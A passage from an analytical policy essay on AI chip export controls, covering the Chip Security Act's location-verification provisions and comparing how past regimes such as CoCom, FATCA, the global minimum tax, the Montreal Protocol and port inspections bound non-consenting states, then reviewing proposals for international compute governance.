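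The bill also became weaker between March and June. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The March version also required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, while the June text only allows Commerce to impose that duty. Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each chip's location and user, without which return requests could not work.

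The Chip Security Act got a second chance at the end of the year as part of the 2027 defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the act as one of three export control bills in the House's final version. The negotiators may have changed details of the June text. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, confirm that the defense bill contains new chip-tracking requirements for businesses and report that the House could vote that week. The defense bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed it.

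### Objections to compulsory verification

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, replied in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America. The H100 prototype supports Foster's claim that a chip can perform the check. The association has a better case that the requirements are untested, since nobody has published a trial across thousands of chips whose owners had a reason to cheat. The lack of testing matters less because the bill also allows other options, such as audits, so Commerce could begin with established methods while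 companies test the new one.

Industry groups also fear losing foreign customers, who might prefer a chip that does not report to an American company. The June text allows a waiver if the requirements would put American companies at an undue disadvantage against foreign chips, but Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Supporters expect sales to rise instead, because officials could allow more chips into countries like Malaysia if they could see that the chips stayed there. The text requires Commerce to recommend where it could relax country restrictions for chips with a mechanism. If Commerce then relaxed those restrictions, countries would gain access to more chips by accepting verification, much as Gulf countries did by accepting security conditions.

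Location checks intrude less on privacy than audits do. A delay measurement reveals where a chip is but not what it computes, while an auditor who reads billing records learns a good deal about a company's customers. Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad. Under the June text, Commerce must explain how its rule would work in those countries and be flexible where their laws require it. Commerce must also prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms. How much protection these instructions give will depend on the rule Commerce writes.

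Foreign governments may worry more about the controls that could follow a location check. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained functions for tracking it or shutting it down remotely, which Nvidia denied. A government in Southeast Asia could reasonably ask the same question before building its public services on American chips. The sponsors address this concern with a clause saying that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or any physical change to the hardware. The clause leaves Commerce's powers under other laws intact, so a suspicious government would still have to trust Washington not to use them or look for another supplier.

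Verification does give such a government a better reason to enforce, because a country that could show where its chips were would be easier to distinguish from one that let them go. BIS listed Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026 despite their enforcement efforts, perhaps partly because it could not tell how many chips had stayed in place. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. With a reliable register, a government accused of letting those chips through could check the claim against its own data centers.

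## How other regimes bind those who do not consent

Verification can help a willing government prove that its chips have stayed in place, but an unwilling government can ignore the results. Governments faced the same problem long before AI chips, when they tried to control arms technology, bank secrecy, corporate tax, ozone-damaging chemicals and unsafe ships, and in each case some state could earn money by staying out.

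### Controls that rest on goodwill

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in January 1950, to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" that was not based on a treaty. Members had to agree unanimously to add a good to the lists, but they remained free to depart from them. About a dozen staff ran the organisation on roughly $500,000 a year. In 1951 Congress denied American aid to countries that let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc, but this threat must have lost most of its force once Europe and Japan no longer needed the aid.

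In 1981, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for milling ship propellers. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. CoCom's rules prohibited exporting machines that could cut along three or more independent axes, and these had nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the company told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and told its own ministry that the computers were for simpler equipment. Both ministries approved the exports. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, disguised as drilling machines.

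Accounts differ on whether the deal was discovered because an employee of a trading company involved in it told CoCom or because American officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more in sales. The two deals had brought in about $28 million. If the company's profit margin was the same on all these sales, the deals were worth the risk as long as the chance of this punishment was below about 28%.

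Other members were no stricter. In October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, a Norwegian report named companies in France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain as suspected violators, and only West Germany had answered Norway's requests for cooperation. When allied governments did investigate, they found more offences. Bown (2023) recounts that few NATO members seem to have enforced their own laws adequately.

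Japan tightened its export law within months, after members of Congress called for a ban on Toshiba products. In 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Embarrassment and the alliance with Washington may also have influenced Japan, but the threat to its sales in America probably did more to change its law than decades of CoCom membership had.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Two years later, a larger group that included Russia founded its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has even less control over its members. CoCom's members could at least object to one another's exceptional sales, whereas Wassenaar's founding text makes the decision to allow or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

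Wassenaar's members still need consensus to add an item to the common lists, so Russia has been able to block several additions. SIPRI's review of 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports that a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. The United States has also begun to reward countries that do so. In September 2024, BIS created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls on certain new technologies. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that had adopted or announced such controls, nine of them in Europe. This approach gets around the Russian veto, but the eleven were already close to the US position. A transit state that earns more from the trade than it would from easier licences has no reason to join them.

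### Bank secrecy and the holdouts

In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies told each tax haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information or face sanctions. By the end of the year, the havens had signed more than 300. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured the effect with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data show how much the residents of each country held in banks in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. This let them see what happened to French deposits in Switzerland after France and Switzerland signed a treaty, and whether French deposits rose elsewhere.

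A treaty with a haven reduced deposits there by about 11%, but little of the money returned to its owners' home countries. French deposits grew in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the campaign began, the havens together held as much as before, but deposits had shifted from those with many treaties to those with few. In a secretly taped conversation, the wealth manager of one of the richest people in France suggested moving her $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had not agreed to share information with France.

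The treaties were also weak where they applied, because a tax office could request information only about a named person it already had good reason to suspect. American officials made 894 requests worldwide between 2006 and 2010, about 180 a year, while one Swiss bank had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned that bank, the average client's chance of being the subject of one would have been below 1% a year.

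Havens had to sign at least 12 treaties but could choose convenient partners, and nearly a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one "big bang" agreement would work better, as the theory of closing havens together predicts. Their 11% figure is only a rough measure of tax evasion, because the data include companies' lawful deposits and don't identify the real owner of an account held in a shell company's name.

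**American withholding.** The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) puts pressure directly on foreign banks, which must report their American customers' accounts to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, whoever pays it American dividends or interest must withhold 30%. Suppose a bank in a haven receives $50 million a year in such payments and earns $2 million in fees from Americans with secret accounts. Refusing would cost it $15 million a year to protect $2 million in fees, so it will report the accounts or close them, whatever its government thinks of American tax law. The threat against banks that financed Russian trade also relied on their dependence on American payments.

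Research reviewed in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) suggests that FATCA changed behaviour. Investment from tax havens in American shares fell significantly, as one would expect if fewer Americans were investing at home through secret foreign accounts. Some of these investors apparently switched to real estate and art, which banks do not have to report.

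FATCA mainly serves the United States. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, extends automatic reporting to more than a hundred countries. Each year, a participating country's tax office receives details of accounts that its residents hold in other participating countries, without having to name a suspect.

Casi and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing the change in deposits in each haven after it passed its reporting law with the change in other countries over the same period. Their data run from late 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020), the published version, estimates that haven deposits fell by 11.5%. In the working paper, the estimated fall was 27.9% when they excluded EU countries, where an earlier law had already reduced secrecy.

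That is about as large as the effect of a single bilateral treaty in the earlier study, but this time most of the other havens had joined the standard too. The United States was the only major financial center that had not. Casi and colleagues find that about $45 billion left the havens while deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion.

These figures don't prove that the same money moved, and Casi and colleagues could not measure how much its owners brought home. The 11.5% may also be somewhat too high, because any money moved from a haven to a comparison country would lower deposits in one group and raise them in the other, and so be counted twice. The EU Tax Observatory's ten-year review, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), nevertheless concludes that the standard has significantly reduced the scope for cross-border evasion, despite remaining shortcomings.

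*Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, argues that the United States should join and that a withholding penalty like FATCA's would bring in more countries and banks. The penalty would probably work on small holdouts, but it would be much harder to use against the United States, because any country that imposed it would endanger its own access to the world's largest financial market.

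### A tax that another country can collect

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a French company has a subsidiary that earns $100 million in a tax haven with a 5% rate. The haven collects $5 million, and France collects the remaining $10 million from the parent. If France did not apply the rules, other countries where the group operates could collect the $10 million instead.

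The haven's low rate now saves the company nothing. If the haven raises its rate to 15%, the company still pays $15 million, but the haven keeps all of it. The legal scholar Ruth Mason calls such a rule a "fiscal fail-safe", because one state's failure to tax triggers another state's right to do so. The haven doesn't have to agree to the rule. Once enough other countries apply it, the haven's best response is to collect the tax itself before they do.

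Several havens have raised their own taxes on large companies to meet the global minimum. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% from 2025. Ireland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates adopted top-up taxes that bring large companies' bills up to the minimum, so that they collect the extra revenue themselves. These laws are good evidence that governments responded, but weaker evidence that companies end up paying more, since a haven can return part of the tax through grants or credits. The minimum-tax rules also exempt some profit, based on a company's wages and physical assets in a country, which leaves countries some room to compete for real investment such as factories.

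In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from collection by third countries, on the ground that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. A haven may still tax these companies first. But the American tax is only 12.6% and gives credit for 90% of the tax a company has paid abroad, so the sums come out differently:

| Parent company and haven's rate | Haven collects | Parent's country collects | Company pays |
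|---|---|---|---|
| French, 5% | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| French, 15% | $15 million | Nothing | $15 million |
| American, 5% | $5 million | $8.1 million | $13.1 million |
| American, 15% | $15 million | Nothing | $15 million |

When a haven raises its rate to 15%, an American company now pays $1.9 million more. The increase can be larger because US law pools a company's foreign income. Spare credits from high-tax countries may eliminate the American tax on the haven's profits, and the company then pays $5 million at the low rate and $15 million at the high one. The haven therefore has a reason to tax American companies lightly again, though it gives up revenue by doing so.

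The United States obtained this exemption by threatening retaliation. In 2025, Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, and dropped the proposal after the other G7 governments accepted the exemption.

### Trade bans and ship inspections

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Without further rules, manufacturers could have moved to a country that had not signed. The protocol therefore bans its parties from trading these chemicals with non-parties and from importing non-parties' products that contain them. It exempts non-parties that can show they keep to the limits.

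Suppose a country earns $200 million a year from exporting refrigerators, and giving up CFCs would cost it $50 million a year. If the parties buy 20% of its exports, staying out costs it $40 million a year in lost sales, so it stays out. If they buy 30%, staying out costs $60 million, so it joins. Its own market then closes to the remaining outsiders, so each new party makes the next country more likely to join.

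Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and the parties have phased out more than 98% of the controlled chemicals. The trade ban contributed, but so did the affordable substitutes that manufacturers developed and a fund that paid many of developing countries' conversion costs. The ban and the fund probably reinforced each other. In the example, a payment of $20 million a year would reduce the country's costs to $30 million, so it would join once the parties bought 15% of its exports instead of 25%.

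Shipowners can avoid one state's safety rules by registering in another. Port states counter this by inspecting foreign ships whatever flag they fly and holding them until the owners fix dangerous faults. Under the main conventions, a ship from a state that has not ratified them gets no better treatment than any other. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections, which made it harder for owners to pick a lenient port nearby. The authorities now inspect ships from poorly performing registries more often and can ban repeat offenders from the whole region.

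A 2008 study of Swedish records by Pierre Cariou and colleagues found that inspectors reported 63% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because inspectors tend to choose ships that look bad, and a ship with unusually many faults one year will often have fewer the next. Inspectors also can't reach ships that stay away from their ports, as many of the old tankers carrying Russian oil to Asia do.

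### What the effective regimes have in common

| Regime | Where it acts | Cost of staying out | Evidence of changed behaviour | Who can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom and Wassenaar | National export licences | None under the agreement itself | Widespread violations under CoCom | Any unwilling member |
| Bank treaties of 2009 | Haven governments | Threat of sanctions below 12 treaties | Deposits fell 11% but moved to other havens | Clients of havens without a treaty |
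| FATCA | American payments to foreign banks | 30% of those payments | Less investment in American shares from havens | Owners of real estate and art |
| Common Reporting Standard | Banks in over 100 countries | No withholding penalty | Haven deposits fell 11.5% | Depositors in the United States |
| Minimum tax | The rest of the company's group | Another country takes the revenue | Havens introduced 15% taxes | American companies, in part |
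| Montreal Protocol | Trade in chemicals and products | Lost export markets | Every UN member joined | Illegal producers |
| Port inspection | Ports | Detention or a ban | Fewer faults at the next inspection | Ships that avoid these ports |

The regimes that worked best act at chokepoints that firms cannot easily avoid, such as American payments or European ports. A government can then pressure a foreign firm without help from the firm's own government. These regimes also remove most of what a state or firm gains by staying out. The minimum tax did this most completely, because a haven's low rate no longer attracted firms.

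The G20 threatened havens in 2009 and got them to sign treaties, but so many pairs of countries still had none that depositors moved their money to havens without a treaty with their home country. The reporting standard did better by covering most havens at about the same time, and the money then seems to have gone to the one large financial center outside it. A control that leaves open even one good substitute may therefore be less effective than expected from the number of participating countries.

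Seven regimes are far too few to show how much each feature matters, and governments may choose strong designs mainly for problems they already agree on. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites some broader evidence from a recent study, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

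### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The United States has a better chokepoint than most of these regimes had. A few companies design and make nearly all the best AI chips, so Washington needs fewer partners than the negotiators in Montreal did. Like a bank under FATCA, a government that buys Nvidia chips for its own data centers can lose something valuable by helping others cheat.

A tax haven can escape the minimum tax rules by taxing companies itself, and a country could resume exporting refrigerators by giving up CFCs, but China has no comparable way to regain access to Nvidia's best chips. An offer of access in return for compliance can therefore work with Malaysia or the Emirates, but for China the control has to work by denying supply.

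China is also large enough to build its own chip supply. The Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem in China and India, whose home markets were big enough that they could have kept making CFCs without exporting any. Both countries joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the fund for conversion costs. The closest equivalent for chips would be to offer China the computing power the controls are meant to deny it.

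China can retaliate, too. SIPRI describes how Beijing has used its export controls on critical minerals to respond to American restrictions and punish Japan. The United States used the same kind of leverage to get an exemption in tax. A partner that Washington asks to help enforce chip controls may lose more from reduced access to Chinese minerals than it gains from access to American chips.

Timing also matters more for chips than for taxes or ships. If a tax haven undertaxes a company this year, another country can collect the difference next year, but nobody can take back a model that a laboratory has trained on smuggled chips. Ships return to port repeatedly, while a chip may pass through customs once and then run for years in a building that no inspector visits.

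Violations of the CFC ban can even be detected from abroad. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. AI chips release no such traceable gas, so outsiders have to rely on location checks, inspections or intelligence.

### Certifying countries for AI safety

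Trager and colleagues propose to apply much of this design to civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies, for adopting and enforcing them. According to GovAI's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country without a certificate would lose "valuable trade relationships". Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from that country, and could also refuse to sell it specialised chips.

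Aviation is the closest model. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and if a country does not, the agency can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. The agency does not need the airlines' consent, and an airline that wants to fly to the United States has a strong reason to press its government for better regulation.

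Because members might go easy on outsiders, the proposal says a country may have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort from each member, so each waits for another to do it. Under this rule, members would have to make a joint effort to avoid punishing. CoCom had no comparable rule. The organisation would also monitor companies for poorer countries on request, which lowers the cost of joining much as the Montreal fund did.

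Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could start a cascade of exits, and they suggest that losing a small number of key markets could be enough. In the refrigerator example, a country that joined when members bought 30% of its exports will want to leave if a big departure cuts that share to 20%. They also consider starting with a small group of countries, which would make agreement easier, but the group's market might be too small to attract others.

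Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban. They can find CFCs inside a refrigerator, but a car looks the same whether or not its designers used an AI model from an uncertified country. The parties to the Montreal Protocol decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to ban products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. A ban on selling AI services directly would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything AI helped to make.

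The suggested thresholds also leave a gap. Countries would license training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and data centers with more than about 1,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A developer could therefore train a model that needs a license in a data center that doesn't, where no licensed operator would have to report it. Trager and colleagues say the numbers are examples that regulators would need to adjust.

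The certificate would have the most influence over a country that wants to sell AI abroad and can't make its own chips. It would have little influence over a country with a large home market and its own chip industry. It would not cover military AI. If the United States or China stayed out, members would have to decide whether to close their markets to one of the two leading producers of AI. The exemption in the minimum tax suggests many would look for a compromise.

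### Outsiders in proposals to limit computing

Later proposals focus on computing power, which is easier to count than the use of AI in products. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) examines how countries could check that others are not conducting prohibited training runs. It assumes strong political will, so it deals mainly with participants that cheat rather than states that refuse to take part. For outsiders, it suggests that if export controls keep chips concentrated in a few countries, only those governments have to agree.

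This approach becomes weaker as developers get better at training one model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. A few states outside the agreement could then matter even if none had many chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt the training of models above a set amount of computing. It would regulate chip factories, distribution and users through measures that include export controls, production limits and hardware built not to exceed a ceiling. A country without chip factories would face many of these limits whether or not it signed, because its suppliers would sell it fewer chips or only restricted ones. The proposal needs the cooperation of every country that can make advanced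 chips in quantity, because a single one that refused could undo much of it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain in more detail how such an agreement could survive. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or enforce agreed rules. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most participants, so a government that withdrew its consent could not simply switch the rules off and would remain bound by the agreement. A country that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, but the others would have time to notice and respond.

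Aarne and Petrie also model when two rival blocs would keep to an agreement. They find that a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race could be enough, provided that each side values winning at about 1.5 times the present balance of power and the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning. Suppose the present balance is worth 1 to each bloc, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. (The last two values are invented for illustration.) The expected value of defecting is

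0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.91,

which is less than 1, so the bloc stays. If it sees no risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.13 and it leaves.

The result depends on what each government believes about the danger, and trade penalties cannot settle that question. It also assumes that the agreement removes the major risks as long as both blocs comply. A third country with its own chip factories would weaken that assumption, because the two blocs would give up the race and still face the danger from that country.
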